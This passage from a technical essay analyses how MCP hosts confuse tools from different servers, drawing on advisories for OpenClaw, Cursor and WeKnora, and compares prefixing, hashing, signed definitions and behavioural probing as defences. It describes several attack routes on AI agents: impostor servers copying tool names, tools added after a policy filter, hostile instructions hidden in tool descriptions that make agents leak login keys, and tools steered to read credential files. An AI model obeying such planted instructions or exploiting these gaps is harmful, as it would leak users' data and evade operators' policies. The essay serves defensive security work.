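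GitHub rated the flaw moderate, while GitLab's *GHSA-7jx5-9fjg-hp4m* (2026) rates it high, at 8.2 out of 10. GitLab scored it on the assumption that an attacker needs no privileges and could cause a serious loss of confidential data, but only a small effect on data integrity.

### Tools that OpenClaw added after the filter

A second OpenClaw advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026), appeared in April. It concerns tools from bundled MCP servers and from servers that use the Language Server Protocol (LSP), through which editors obtain information about code. OpenClaw prepared the agent's tools in this order:

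1. It assembled its core tools.
2. It removed the tools that the operator's policy did not allow.
3. It added the bundled MCP and LSP tools to what remained.

A bundled tool could therefore stay available even though the policy denied it. The fault affected allow and deny lists, owner-only tools, and restrictions on sandboxes and subagents (helper agents that work for the main one). Even a default-deny policy, which refuses everything it does not explicitly allow, would have failed because OpenClaw did not apply it to the tools added late.

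OpenClaw would have offered the agent a correctly named tool even if the operator had written a correct rule against it, so nobody had to disguise a tool. The supplier of the bundled tools controlled only which tools arrived in the third step.

The fault could occur only when OpenClaw had a configured source of bundled tools and a policy that should have restricted them. GitLab describes it as a local failure to enforce policy that did not let an outsider take over OpenClaw remotely, and scores it at 5.2. OpenClaw's developers fixed it in version 2026.4.20.

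### Where each product failed

The cases correspond to different points in the chain from a tool's definition to its permissions:

| Case | Point of failure | What the host trusted | What the other party could set | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeKnora | Registry | A key built from the names of the service and the tool | The tool's name, and perhaps the service's name and age through instructions to the user | 0.3.0 |
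| Cursor | Routing | The tool's name without the server | The tool's name | 2.3.21 for local servers; no confirmation for remote ones |
| OpenClaw's ACP client | Permission | A name like a read operation, or a declared kind | Both | 2026.2.23 |
| OpenClaw's bundled tools | Order of steps | A policy filter that had already run | The tools on offer | 2026.4.20 |

In WeKnora, the normalisation function *N* could give two tools the same key. Cursor's *N* produced separate keys, but the code that executed the call dropped the part of the key that distinguished them. OpenClaw's ACP client failed at *C*, the step that assigns a capability label, because it labelled calls as reads without verifying the sender's claim that they were. For its bundled tools, OpenClaw had the right permissions in *P* but did not check them.

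Fixing one of these flaws would not have fixed the others. If WeKnora's developers had chosen a separator that never appears inside a name, an attacker could no longer have caused a collision by moving a word across the boundary, but could still have caused one by copying both names. That change would not have helped Cursor, which confused tools that already had distinct names. Correct routing would not have helped OpenClaw either, because a call could reach the tool it named and still run without the required approval.

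The harm also differs. WeKnora and Cursor could send a request and its arguments to the wrong provider, even if the user had approved the call. The OpenClaw faults removed a check on a tool the agent had selected, so a user who had seen a prompt might have stopped the call.

### Evidence of real attacks

None of the advisories reports an attack on a real user. For WeKnora, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded on 9 March 2026 that a proof of concept existed, that attackers could not readily automate the attack, and that its technical impact was partial. In June the Exploit Prediction Scoring System gave the WeKnora flaw about a 0.26% chance of being exploited within 30 days, lower than its estimate for roughly five in six catalogued flaws.

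Misbinding has happened in real use. Cursor users sent commands to the wrong machines and queries to the wrong accounts, but in those reports the users had chosen and trusted the servers, and there was no sign of an attacker.

The lack of known attacks would be stronger evidence that none have happened if this flaw left obvious damage. Most of the Cursor reports began when a user saw an error message, noticed a missing result or compared the servers' logs. An attacker would copy the trusted tool's schema to avoid the error, and would return a plausible result. If the chat also named the trusted server, as one Cursor user described, the user would have little reason to investigate.

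## The case for unique tool names

Calls in WeKnora and Cursor could go to the wrong server even though both put a server name in front of each tool's name. WeKnora let one tool overwrite another that had the same key, and Cursor ignored the prefix when it ran a tool. A developer who avoids those mistakes might not need a more elaborate defense than unique tool names.

The argument for this view starts from what a host already knows, which is the connection that each tool came from. It can confuse two tools only if it later discards that information. A host can therefore keep tools apart in four steps:

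1. Give each server a nickname that no other server on the host has.
2. Combine the nickname and the tool's name so that two different tools never get the same key.
3. Check the finished keys for duplicates, and refuse to continue if there are any.
4. Use the whole key for routing and permissions, and send the server its tool's original name.

The host does all of this, so MCP doesn't have to change, and an untrusted provider cannot get around the scheme by ignoring it. If quickcharts adds its own read_invoice, that tool gets a separate key. The worker's approval for ledger does not cover it, so the host asks the worker before running it.

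Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* examined 1,470 servers from two public registries and found that, without prefixes, 775 of the 12,643 tools it counted, about 6%, had colliding names. The name `search` appeared on 32 servers, and `get_user` and `execute_query` on 11 each. By contrast, no converted names collided in the sample of 369 tools described earlier.

A user connects only a few servers. If people picked them at random, about one pair in 2,200 would both offer a tool named search. But someone who connects two document services is much more likely to get two search tools. The researchers wanted MCP to add formal namespaces, and advised client developers to generate namespaces from server names in the meantime.

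### MCP's naming rules

The rules on tool names in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) go back to SEP-986, a proposal now kept as a historical record. It allowed names of up to 64 characters and permitted slashes, partly to let developers build hierarchical names such as user-profile/update. Names were supposed to be unique "within their namespace", but the proposal did not define a namespace. Its entry under "Security Implications" is "None", on the grounds that a standard format adds no new risks.

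That is fair for the format alone, since a list of permitted characters doesn't help anyone impersonate a server. But the proposal permitted dots and slashes, which some model interfaces reject, so hosts have to replace those characters and can create name collisions by doing so. It also recommended keeping old, non-conforming names as aliases for at least one major version, and an alias can carry permissions from one tool to another.

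By the current revision, 2026-07-28, the maximum length had doubled to 128 characters and the slash had gone. On uniqueness, Model Context Protocol now makes three recommendations:

- A tool's name should be unique within its server.
- A client or proxy that combines tools from several servers should "implement a disambiguation strategy such as prefixing tool names with a server identifier".
- It should not rely on the name a server gives itself, because two servers can give the same one.

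Each of these is a "should", which in internet standards means a recommendation that developers may depart from for good reason. A host can therefore give two tools the same key and still comply with MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) says that a server's stated name is for display, logging and debugging. The protocol's list of changes since November 2025 does not mention unique names or namespaces.

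The official Python software does little to enforce the naming rules. The function in Model Context Protocol's *tool_name_validation* checks one name at a time for length and permitted characters. If a name fails, the software logs a warning and registers the tool anyway. This check cannot detect that another server offers a tool with the same name, so the host has to check for duplicates.

### Prefixes in shipped products

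Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, has used two designs. In the first, which includes the commit *[MCP] Sanitize MCP tool names to ensure they are compatible*, Codex joined the prefix mcp, the server name and the tool name into one string, such as mcp__server_one__tool_two, and replaced any character that OpenAI's interface rejects. It stored the original server and tool names with this string and used them to call the tool. If two tools had exactly the same full name, it skipped the second and logged a warning. According to a comment in the code, a hash also keeps tools such as foo.bar and foo_bar apart, but the commit adds a hash only to names longer than 64 characters.

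Version 0.121.0, released in April 2026, introduced the second design, which stores the server's nickname and the tool's name as separate fields. *MCP Tool Namespace Unification* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the bug that led to the change. Codex loaded some tools at the start of a session and others on demand, and it recorded the two groups in different formats. When the model used one format and the table held the other, the lookup failed without an error and the tool seemed not to exist.

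Vaughan writes in *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI* that the nickname comes from the user's configuration file. One reviewer of the change worried that MCP tools with the new names could bypass a rule that reserved certain operations for a built-in JavaScript tool. Developers who change how a host names tools also have to check every permission rule that refers to the old names.

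Some model interfaces now also support separate fields for the server and the tool. OpenAI's *function calling* guide recommends namespaces for cases such as two search tools, one for customer records and one for support tickets. In OpenRouter's *OpenAIResponseFunctionToolCall*, a call has an optional namespace field that can identify an MCP server. If the model returns the server and the tool separately, the host doesn't have to split a combined name and risk misreading it.

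The OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents, is stricter and by default raises an error when two servers offer tools with the same name. This prevents misbinding, but it also lets any connected server stop the agent from working by adding a tool with a name another server already uses, such as search.

hashwnath, in *feat(mcp)*, proposed server prefixes as an option called include_server_in_tool_names. An automated review found that servers named a-b and a_b would both get the prefix a_b, so that their run tools would both become a_b__run. The later one would silently receive the calls. hashwnath responded by moving the duplicate check so that it also ran after the prefixing. OpenAI has since released an option with the same name, which developers have to switch on.

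The code editor Zed adds a prefix to a tool's name only when names conflict. In Fenner and Brandt's version, in *agent*, built-in tools always keep their names, and Zed leaves out any MCP tool whose prefixed name still matches an existing one. But the code compares prefixed names only with the tools' original names, so it misses a match between two prefixed names. Two prefixed names could match if two servers offered the same 34-character tool name and their identifiers shared the first 29 characters.

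Another drawback of prefixing only on conflict is that a tool's name depends on what else the user has connected. Ledger's tool would be read_invoice until quickcharts copied it, and ledger_read_invoice afterwards. If the worker then disconnected ledger, quickcharts' tool would become plain read_invoice. A host that stored approvals under these names would apply the approval for ledger's tool to quickcharts' tool.

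A server can also add the prefix itself. GitLab's *Allow MCP tool prefixing* lets the user set the prefix in a request header, for clients that would otherwise reject duplicate tools. This helps when the servers are trusted, but an attacker's server can ignore the header.

### Joining two names safely

A rule for building keys is one-to-one if different inputs always produce different outputs. The simplest rule, *N*(*s*, *n*) = *s* + "_" + *n*, is not. Suppose two different pairs of names give the same key, and call the longer server name *s*₂. Then there is some text *x* for which

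*s*₂ = *s*₁ + "_" + *x*  and  *n*₁ = *x* + "_" + *n*₂.

In the earlier example of servers called acme and acme_ledger, *x* is the word "ledger", which can belong to either the server or the tool. The equations also show that a collision needs an underscore in both the longer server name and the first tool's name, so forbidding underscores in either server names or tool names is enough to prevent it. Server names are easier to restrict because the host controls the nicknames of servers. Gemini CLI already advises users to avoid underscores in server names, but a host could reject such names outright.

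If the host has to accept underscores on both sides, it can use a reserved separator, a string that never occurs inside a name. Cursus, a software library with its own MCP tools, replaces each dot in its internal names with two underscores. It can reverse the change because none of its tool or namespace names contains two underscores in a row.

Cursus has a fixed set of names, but a host that accepts names from outside needs a slightly stricter rule. A server named a_ with a tool named b and a server named a with a tool named _b both produce a___b, although none of the four separate names contains a double underscore. The host must therefore also forbid server nicknames that end in an underscore. Then the first double underscore after the start of the nickname always separates the nickname from the tool name.

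Escaping allows any permitted character in either name. The host could write each underscore as _u and each dot as _d, and put _s between the server and the tool. Reading the key from left to right, the host can tell from the letter after each underscore whether the pair stands for an underscore, a dot or the separator. The tool names files.read and files_read also stay distinct, because they become files_dread and files_uread.

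The host can instead begin the key with the length of the server's name. It then reads 4_acme_ledger_read_invoice as the server acme and the tool ledger_read_invoice, because the server's name is four characters long. Two different pairs of names can't produce the same key unless the host has already made them identical by replacing a dot with an underscore.

| Method | Server acme, tool ledger_read_invoice | Server acme_ledger, tool read_invoice |
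|---|---|---|
| Single underscore | acme_ledger_read_invoice | acme_ledger_read_invoice |
| Reserved double underscore | acme__ledger_read_invoice | acme_ledger__read_invoice |
| Escaping | acme_sledger_uread_uinvoice | acme_uledger_sread_uinvoice |
| Length prefix | 4_acme_ledger_read_invoice | 11_acme_ledger_read_invoice |

The escaped names are the hardest to read, which matters because the model reads them when it chooses a tool.

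### Wassette's argument from valid names

Microsoft's Wassette software offers WebAssembly components, a portable form of program, as MCP tools. After somebody suggested that collisions were possible in its normaliser, a pull request contained an argument that they could not happen and a test to support it. GitHub shows the pull request as closed.

The normaliser turns capitals into small letters, keeps letters, digits and hyphens, and replaces everything else with an underscore. The component name wasi:http/types becomes wasi_http_types. The argument that two valid names cannot collide goes as follows:

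1. Component names follow a strict grammar. Each part consists of small letters, digits and hyphens, with a colon between namespace and package and a slash before the interface.
2. Valid names contain no underscores, so every underscore in the result stands for a boundary between parts.
3. Hyphens survive, so foo:bar/baz becomes foo_bar_baz, while foo-bar:baz becomes foo-bar_baz.
4. Wasmtime, the engine that runs the components, rejects names that break the grammar.

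The grammar already provides this reserved separator, and the reasoning is sound for the names it covers. The pull request notes that version numbers contain dots but doesn't explain what happens to them.

The guarantee comes from the grammar, so it does not hold if a developer uses the same function on MCP names. MCP permits both dots and underscores, and the function turns both files.read and files_read into files_read. It also merges names that differ only in capitalization.

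Even when component names are valid, the argument covers only names that differ. If two suppliers give their components the same valid name, a normaliser receives the same text for both and has to return the same key. An attacker who wants a collision would copy the name, so the host needs other information, such as a nickname for the supplier, to tell the two components apart.

### Fitting a key into 64 characters

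A one-to-one rule can still produce duplicate keys if the host has to shorten its result. The strictest model interfaces accept up to 64 characters, each a letter, digit, underscore or hyphen, which allows 64⁶⁴ = 2³⁸⁴ full-length keys. MCP also permits dots and names of up to 128 characters, so there are about 2⁷⁷¹ possible tool names of that length, even before counting server names. Any rule must therefore give some of them the same key. The host can only check for such collisions or make them hard to find.

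Cutting off the end of a tool name makes a matching name easy to find, because an attacker can keep the first part and change the rest. ToolUniverse's *MCP Tool Name Shortening* describes a less drastic method for a collection of scientific tools. It keeps the first word and cuts each later word of four or more letters to its first four, so "consultation" becomes "cons", as would "consumption". When two shortened names match, ToolUniverse adds a suffix from _2 to _999.

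Adding numbers makes tool names unique, but the numbers usually depend on the order in which tools arrive. In the Java framework Spring AI, the first tool to use a name keeps it and the next gets a prefix such as alt_1_ (Tzolov, *Class DefaultMcpToolNamePrefixGenerator*). Suppose ledger and quickcharts both offer read_invoice, and ledger connects first on Monday but quickcharts does on Tuesday. Unless the host saved Monday's list, read_invoice now refers to quickcharts' tool. If the host stored the worker's approval under that name, the approval now applies to the wrong provider's tool, even though every name was unique on both days.

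The agent software lash limits this problem by putting the server's name at the start of each tool's name. It then numbers any names that still match, for example because two server names differ only in capitalization. Its code includes a warning against changing the naming scheme, because configuration files and saved records refer to tools by their full names. A number assigned in loading order may change between sessions, while those files keep the old one.

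A hash depends only on the text, so the order of the tools doesn't change it. A Drupal module added a 32-digit hexadecimal hash to every tool name. Once Claude Code added its prefix, the names often exceeded its 64-character limit. In *Tool names easily exceed Claude Code's 64-character limit*, askibinski proposed keeping only the first eight digits of the hash.

Eight hexadecimal digits have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. Among 1,000 tools, the chance that any two share a value by accident is about 1 in 8,600. An attacker who wants to match one chosen value needs about 4.3 billion tries on average, which would take about seven minutes on a computer that tests ten million names a second.

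The attacker may also need to match the readable part of the key. In the coding agent VT Code, *vtcode-core 0.104.2* keeps the first 55 characters of a long name and adds an underscore and an eight-digit hash. Those 55 characters start with the provider's nickname, so quickcharts could not match a ledger tool by changing its own tool's name. But VT Code replaces unusual characters before it calculates the hash, so two long names get the same hash, without anyone searching for a match, if they differ only in that one has a dot where the other has an underscore.

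Codex's first design avoided this by hashing the original text, but it kept all 40 digits of the hash, which left 24 characters for everything else. The prefix mcp__quickcharts__ takes up 18 of those, so the model would see only six characters of the tool's name. Sixteen digits would be a reasonable compromise, since an attacker would need about 18 billion billion tries to match a chosen value.

These odds would not matter much if the host compared its finished keys, which are all in memory, and refused duplicates. It can also treat the short name as a label for the model and keep the full pair of server and tool names for its own use. VT Code keeps a full internal name, mcp::provider::tool, but when it runs a tool, it passes its MCP client only the tool's original name. Correct routing then depends on how the client interprets that name, and Cursor went wrong at this same step.

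### Who a nickname identifies

The main objection to unique names is that a prefix is a local nickname and doesn't establish who runs the server. The key mcp_ledger_read_invoice refers to the read_invoice tool on whichever server is registered as ledger on this host. If the worker registers an attacker's server under that nickname, its tool gets a key that is unique and correctly formed but misleading about who runs the server.

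Defenders of prefixes can reply that the user chose the nickname. A worker who types "ledger" next to the address of the company's accounts server has already decided whom to trust, and the host only has to respect that decision. This reply holds if four conditions are met:

- The person who assigned the nickname knew who ran the server.
- The host took the nickname from the user's settings and not from the server's description of itself.
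- The host refuses a second server with the same nickname, including one that matches only after normalisation.
- The nickname still leads to the same operator as when the user gave the approval.

A company can meet all four if it manages its employees' settings and runs ledger at a fixed internal address. Individuals often can't, because they may copy a nickname from a provider's instructions or, as in the WeKnora scenario, replace a trusted service at an attacker's suggestion.

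The last condition can fail even if the user does nothing. In one of Vaughan's sample configurations, the nickname "confluence" belongs to a package that the npx command downloads and runs. If the package changes owners, the nickname and every key built from it stay the same.

According to Cloudflare's *mcp client api*, each connection gets a random eight-character ID by default. A developer can instead supply a stable ID, such as github, which then appears in tool names and in stored login data. The stable ID is easier for a person or model to understand, but a replacement server under the same ID could inherit whatever the host has stored there. A server given a new random ID would have no stored data to inherit.

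Even when all four conditions hold, a nickname only keeps the host from mixing up two tools. The model may still choose an attacker's tool with a different name.

### A public registry of tool names

If local nicknames carry too little meaning, a public authority could assign the names. *An IANA Registry for Model Context Protocol Tool Surface Names* (Morrison, 2026) proposes the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which keeps the official lists of many internet identifiers. The proposal is an individual draft from August 2026 with no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards.

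Each registry entry would link a tool name to a public specification of its arguments, results, behaviour and required login, and record who may change the entry. Expert reviewers would reject a name that duplicated or overlapped with an existing one. A company could give its tools a common prefix, such as acme_, and reviewers would normally turn away unrelated applicants for a prefix that someone else had used first. Clients would compare a server's tools with the registered specifications and reject any that didn't match.

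These rules govern who can register a name, but they don't stop an unregistered server from using it. Morrison acknowledges that the registry cannot cryptographically enforce ownership of a prefix. Quickcharts could therefore offer a tool under a registered name, copy the published schema and pass the comparison.

The registry's stated purpose is to ensure that two servers with the same tool name offer the same function, which requires different servers to share names. That would help a developer switch from one search provider to another. But if a host attached permissions to registered names, every server that offered a matching tool would receive those permissions, and the registry would publish the details an attacker needs to copy.

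The draft would also exclude many existing tools. It allows only lowercase letters, digits and underscores in names, so getUser and admin.tools.list, two of MCP's examples of valid names, could not be registered without changes. The initial list has four entries, all tools from Morrison's own company.

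## The case for binding a tool to its server and its definition

A server's nickname can stay the same while its operator changes, and every permission built on that nickname then passes to the new operator. Supporters of binding would attach each permission to the combination of a server's verified identity, a tool's name, and a digest of the tool's definition. A digest is a short code that a program calculates from a text, and it changes whenever the text does. If quickcharts copied ledger's read_invoice exactly, it would still lack ledger's identity, so the worker's approval would not apply to the copy.

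### The comparison with software packages

The argument is based on an analogy with package registries such as npm and PyPI, where programmers download code by name. In *Systematization of Knowledge*, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) recount that these registries thrived on openness at first, but malicious packages forced them to adopt stronger signing and verify publishers. Anbiaee and colleagues think MCP faces a similar problem and call a tool "a provider-bound authority to act".

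A registry can protect a name by checking who publishes under it. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes a scheme in which a publisher signs each package. The registry adds its own signature only after it checks the publisher's signature, recalculates the hash of the source files and confirms that the publisher may use the namespace.

Package managers also tie a name to specific content by storing the content's hash. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) argues that MCP clients should store a hash of each tool definition a user approves, and ask for approval again if the definition changes. Phones already do something similar when an app update declares new capabilities.

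Somebody still has to decide which server is the right one to begin with. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of package registries, mentions trust on first use as one option. A host could save a server's identity at the first connection and expect the same one afterwards. This needs no outside authority, but if the worker first connects to an impostor, the host will treat the impostor as the right server from then on. A company can avoid this by putting ledger's identity in its employees' settings beforehand.

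A digest of a remote MCP tool's definition covers much less than a package hash does. The package hash covers the code that runs on the user's machine, whereas the remote tool's code stays on the server, and the host receives only the definition to hash.

### What can identify a server

The host needs an identity that a server cannot simply choose for itself, which rules out the name a server gives. The remaining candidates each have a weakness:

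| Server | Identity | What it establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | Web address with a valid certificate | The host reached that address | The address can pass to a new owner |
| Remote | Provider's signing key | The holder of the key signed the server's statement or definitions | A thief can use the key, and one key may cover several servers |
| Local | Launch command | Which program the host started, with which settings | The same command can run different code tomorrow |
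| Local | Package hash | Exactly which files the host is running | Every update changes it |
| Local | Publisher's signing key | Who published the files | It covers any release the publisher signs, including a bad one |

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind https addresses, uses certificates. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, points out that a certificate for an attacker's own domain is as valid as any other. The host therefore has to compare the server's address with the one it saved. Saving the certificate would be stricter, but owners replace certificates regularly, which would break the match each time.

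A signing key lets the provider move to a new address without losing its identity. The provider signs with a private key, and hosts check the signature with the matching public key. If the provider runs several servers under one key, the host also needs a way to tell them apart, such as an identifier in the signed text.

A launch command alone is a weak way to identify a local server. The npx command in Vaughan's sample configuration downloads a package by name, so the code that runs depends on what the registry supplies. A package hash identifies the exact files, but two copies of the same server have the same hash. The Cursor user with two Snowflake accounts may well have had identical files behind both connections, and only the settings would have shown which account each one used. A host should therefore save the launch settings along with the hash or the publisher's key.

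Whether a host should save a hash or a key depends on how the user wants to handle updates. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi et al., 2026) describes hosts that save the publisher's key and check the signature on every later release. Updates then need no new approval, but the publisher can change the code without asking the user. A host that saves the package hash would prompt the user for approval again after every update, and a user who sees that prompt every week will probably stop reading it.

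### From a definition to a digest

Two programs can write the same definition with different spacing or with the fields in a different order. A hash function would treat these as different texts, so the host first converts the definition to a canonical form, meaning a single agreed way of writing it. The usual standard for JSON, the format MCP uses, is the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), published as RFC 8785. It removes optional spacing, sorts the fields of each object, and fixes how to write numbers and text. Ledger's input schema becomes a single line:

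```json
{"properties":{"invoice_number":{"type":"string"}},"required":["invoice_number"],"type":"object"}
```

The host then applies SHA-256, a hash function that turns a text of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. For a definition *d*, the digest is

*h* = SHA-256(JCS(*d*)).

An attacker who wanted a different definition with the same digest would need about 2²⁵⁶ tries by brute force.

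JCS keeps lists in their original order. If ledger's developers rearranged a list of required arguments, the digest would change even though the schema's meaning had not, and the worker would get an unnecessary prompt. Metere's system also sorts lists. That is fine for the documents it signs, whose lists hold web addresses and capabilities in no particular order, but dangerous for schemas. JSON Schema can describe list items by position, for example the account to pay from first and the account to pay to second. If a server swapped those two descriptions, a digest calculated from sorted lists would stay the same.

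The host also has to choose which fields to hash. The Rust library assay-core, a framework for evaluating agents, hashes a tool's name, description and input schema, plus a server identifier if the calling program supplies one. It leaves out annotations, so a server could relabel a destructive tool as read-only after approval without changing the digest. In a host such as Gemini CLI, whose rules can depend on annotations, that change could remove a confirmation prompt.

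FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, publishes a recipe for detecting schema changes between deployments by hashing a tool's type, name, version and input schema. Developers can add other fields, but unless they include the tool's description, the hash would stay the same if a server added hostile instructions to that description.

A safe rule is to hash every field that the host shows to the model or the user, or uses in its own decisions. The drawback is that the user is prompted again whenever someone corrects a spelling mistake in a description.

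### The record and the match

When the worker approves ledger's tool, the host saves a record like this one, in which D1 stands for the 64-digit digest:

```json
{
  "server": "https://ledger.example",
  "tool": "read_invoice",
  "definition_digest": "sha256:D1",
  "label": "read invoices"
}
```

This record is the binding. Under the naming scheme described earlier, a tool's permissions were *P*(*C*(*N*(*s*, *n*))), so security depended on whether *N* gave tools from different servers different names. With a binding, the permissions become *P*(*C*(*i*, *n*, *h*)), where *i* is the server's verified identity, *n* the tool's original name and *h* the digest. The host can still normalise names for the model, because permissions no longer depend on the normalised name.

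The host uses the record as follows:

1. It connects to a server and verifies the server's identity.
2. It fetches the tool definitions and calculates a digest for each.
3. When the model asks for a tool, it finds the connection and the definition that belong to the model's choice.
4. It compares the identity, original name and digest with its saved records.
5. If all three match one record, it grants the permissions that go with that record's label.
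6. It sends the call over the connection it has just checked.

The last step guards against the fault in Cursor. Without it, a host could check ledger's record correctly, then look up the connection by the bare name read_invoice and send the invoice number to quickcharts.

The host has to recalculate the digests of the tool definitions whenever it receives a new tool list, because a server can present a harmless schema when the host first asks and change it before the call, as Metere describes. The host can't check the definition when it calls the tool, because a tools/call request doesn't include it. The model must also see exactly the text that the host hashed.

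Suppose the worker has approved only ledger's original tool. The match then gives these results:

| Tool on offer | Server identity | Name | Digest | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger's tool as approved | ledger | read_invoice | D1 | yes |
| Exact copy from quickcharts | quickcharts | read_invoice | D1 | no |
| Copy from quickcharts under another spelling | quickcharts | Read-Invoice | D2 | no |
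| Ledger's tool with a new field for bank details | ledger | read_invoice | D3 | no |
| Ledger's tool with new code and the old definition | ledger | read_invoice | D1 | yes |

The exact copy has the same digest as the original, so a host that relied on the digest alone would accept it. SHA-256 makes it hard to find a different text with the same digest, but quickcharts can copy the original text. The assay-core library relies on the calling program to prevent this by supplying a server identifier. If the identifier is missing or blank, identical tools on two servers get identical digests. The library also accepts any identifier it receives, so a program that passed in a server's self-declared name would gain little protection.

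Checking a server's identity without a digest of the tool's definition misses later changes to that definition. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of a security team that audits and approves a server. Weeks later, an attacker breaks into the server and rewrites the description of its read_file tool so that agents send out users' login keys. A host that had bound the tool to both its server and its digest would notice that the digest had changed, even though the server's identity had not, and withdraw the approval.

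A digest protects only against changes made after approval. If the definition already contained hostile instructions when the worker approved it, perhaps in Unicode characters that the approval window doesn't display, the host would save a digest of the hostile text and keep accepting it.

### Proposals and their tests

A host can keep binding records on its own, without changing MCP. Three larger proposals would also have providers or registries vouch for tools. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes signed definitions. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry that gives every participant an identity. Metere proposes signed statements that a host checks before it admits a server.

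| System | Tells ledger's tool from an exact copy? | Detects a changed definition? | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| assay-core | Only with a reliable server identifier | Yes, in the fields it hashes | Nine unit tests |
| FastMCP's recipe | No | Only in the type, name, version or schema | None reported |
| ETDI | Yes, if the host saves the provider's key with the approval | Yes | Sample code, no measurements |
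| SMCP | Yes, through the server's registered identity | Only if the registry or the host records the change | Worked examples |
| Metere's admission check | Yes | No | 48 tests and about 41,000 generated attacks |

Under ETDI, a provider signs a tool's whole definition, including its version number and the permissions it needs. The client checks the signature and asks the user to approve the tool. It asks again if a new version appears or if the definition changes without a new version number.

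The published pseudo-code can accept a copy of an approved tool from a different provider. It saves each approval under the tool's ID, with the version, content hash and permissions, but without the provider's key. Suppose the host accepts keys from both ledger and quickcharts, and quickcharts signs an exact copy of ledger's definition, including its ID. The signature is valid and the version and hash match the saved ones, so the function accepts the tool without asking the worker. Bhatt and colleagues present the code as simplified, and a developer could fix this by saving the key or by making the provider part of the ID.

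SMCP would give each user, agent, server and resource a 32-character identity code and a digital credential. Both sides of a connection would prove their identities before any tool call, and the registry could lock an account after misuse. When an agent's implementation changes, the registry updates its details but keeps its identity code. A tool likewise keeps its code even when its operator changes, so a permission attached to the code alone could pass to the new operator. Hou and colleagues support the design with examples and a list matching controls to threats.

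In Metere's system, a server publishes a small signed document at a fixed place on its website. The host checks the signature and confirms that the signer is on the host's own list, that the key has not expired, and that the signer may vouch for the sensitivity level the server claims. If the document lists permitted web addresses, the host also checks the server's address against them. After admitting a server, the host allows only tools whose names exactly match an entry on a list for that server.

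All 48 tests passed. Metere then had a language model, Llama 3.2, generate 27,025 different tool names meant to slip past the list and 14,378 forged documents, and the software rejected them all. These large numbers add little evidence, because exact comparison rejects any name that isn't on the list, and a model without the private key can't produce a valid signature.

A smaller set of adversarial tests was more useful. It showed that an earlier version did not tie a signed document to the server's address, so an attacker could have reused another server's document. Metere fixed this, but the list of addresses is still optional. Metere's company, Enclawed, ships the software.

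Metere also ran the system against Google's Gmail server, which publishes no such document. The host instead relied on a locally signed configuration and blocked a tool that was not on the configuration's list. This shows that a host can restrict an outside server's tools without the provider's help. But the list contains only names, so a changed definition under an approved name would pass. Metere leaves such changes to a separate monitor.

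None of these tests covered the complete match on a host connected to both a trusted server and an exact copy. The matching logic is simple, so it should work if developers implement it correctly, but a routing fault like Cursor's would defeat it.

### New code behind an old definition

The last row of the ledger table shows the main limit of binding. If ledger's operator, or an attacker who has broken into its server, changes the code but not the definition, all three parts of the record still match.

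Such changes happen without any attacker. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 published servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses even though the researchers had fixed the servers' versions. Three were weather tools with new content, and one was an AWS tool that recommends documentation. The other three returned different error messages after a reinstall, because their software kit accepted two major versions of a library. Fixing a server's version therefore doesn't guarantee that its tools will keep behaving the same way.

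Chen and colleagues propose testing a tool's behaviour directly. When a user approves a tool, their system sends it many test requests and saves the responses. Later it repeats a secret selection of those requests and compares the new responses with the saved ones. They tried this with an agent on 16 tasks, after replacing real tools with versions that returned altered values under the same descriptions. The agent received at least one wrong value in 15 tasks without the check and in nine with it.

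The remaining wrong values came from two tools whose altered behaviour the probes hadn't triggered. The agent got a perfect score for task success in every condition, so its score didn't reveal the problem. A complete check could also take 512 requests per tool. Probes can't detect theft that leaves the response unchanged. For example, ledger's new code could return the correct invoice and send a copy to somebody else.

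Sometimes the approved code is itself the problem. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, looked for tools that an attacker could steer to files outside their stated purpose. They planted fake credentials where a tool had no reason to look, then ran each test in three ways:

- a malicious request with no restrictions on the server, to see whether the credentials came back;
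- an ordinary request inside a sandbox, to confirm that the tool still worked;
- the malicious request inside the sandbox, to confirm that the restriction stopped it.

They confirmed 150 cases in this way. In 136 of them, the evidence was that the tool's response contained the exact planted text. One case involved git_add, a tool in Anthropic's server for the version-control system Git that prepares files in a project folder for saving. An attacker who influenced its arguments could name a file outside the folder, and a second tool, which displays prepared changes, would then return the file's contents. This could happen even if the server, the definition and the code were all what the user had approved, so every binding would match. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

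The same study found that 787 of 4,806 servers could handle files although their main purpose was something else. This count only suggests which servers to investigate, since a memory tool, for example, may have good reason to save a file. The 150 confirmed cases are stronger evidence, but they depend on the researchers' judgement of which files each tool should need. The researchers relied partly on a language model to make that judgement and did not measure its accuracy.

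An audit before approval might find such flaws. In March 2026, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard tested nine deliberately vulnerable servers in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*. Their software flagged two by reading the code, and all nine by running them in a sandbox and recording what they did.

This is weaker evidence against reading code than it looks, because the seven missed servers were written in JavaScript, which the software's code reader cannot parse. The software flagged both servers written in Python. The results from running the servers are also doubtful, because five servers with different flaws, including hostile instructions and outdated packages, received the same risk score of 60.7. This suggests that the software was reacting to something they had in common. The test included no safe servers, so it can't show how often the software raises false alarms.

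A valid signature doesn't prove that a tool is safe either. Aun and colleagues built a signed tool that extracts text from scanned documents and secretly keeps data from earlier calls. It later sends a salary sheet from a previous request along with an invoice to its permitted text-recognition service. Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which restricts the addresses a tool may contact, blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address but missed this leak in every trial.

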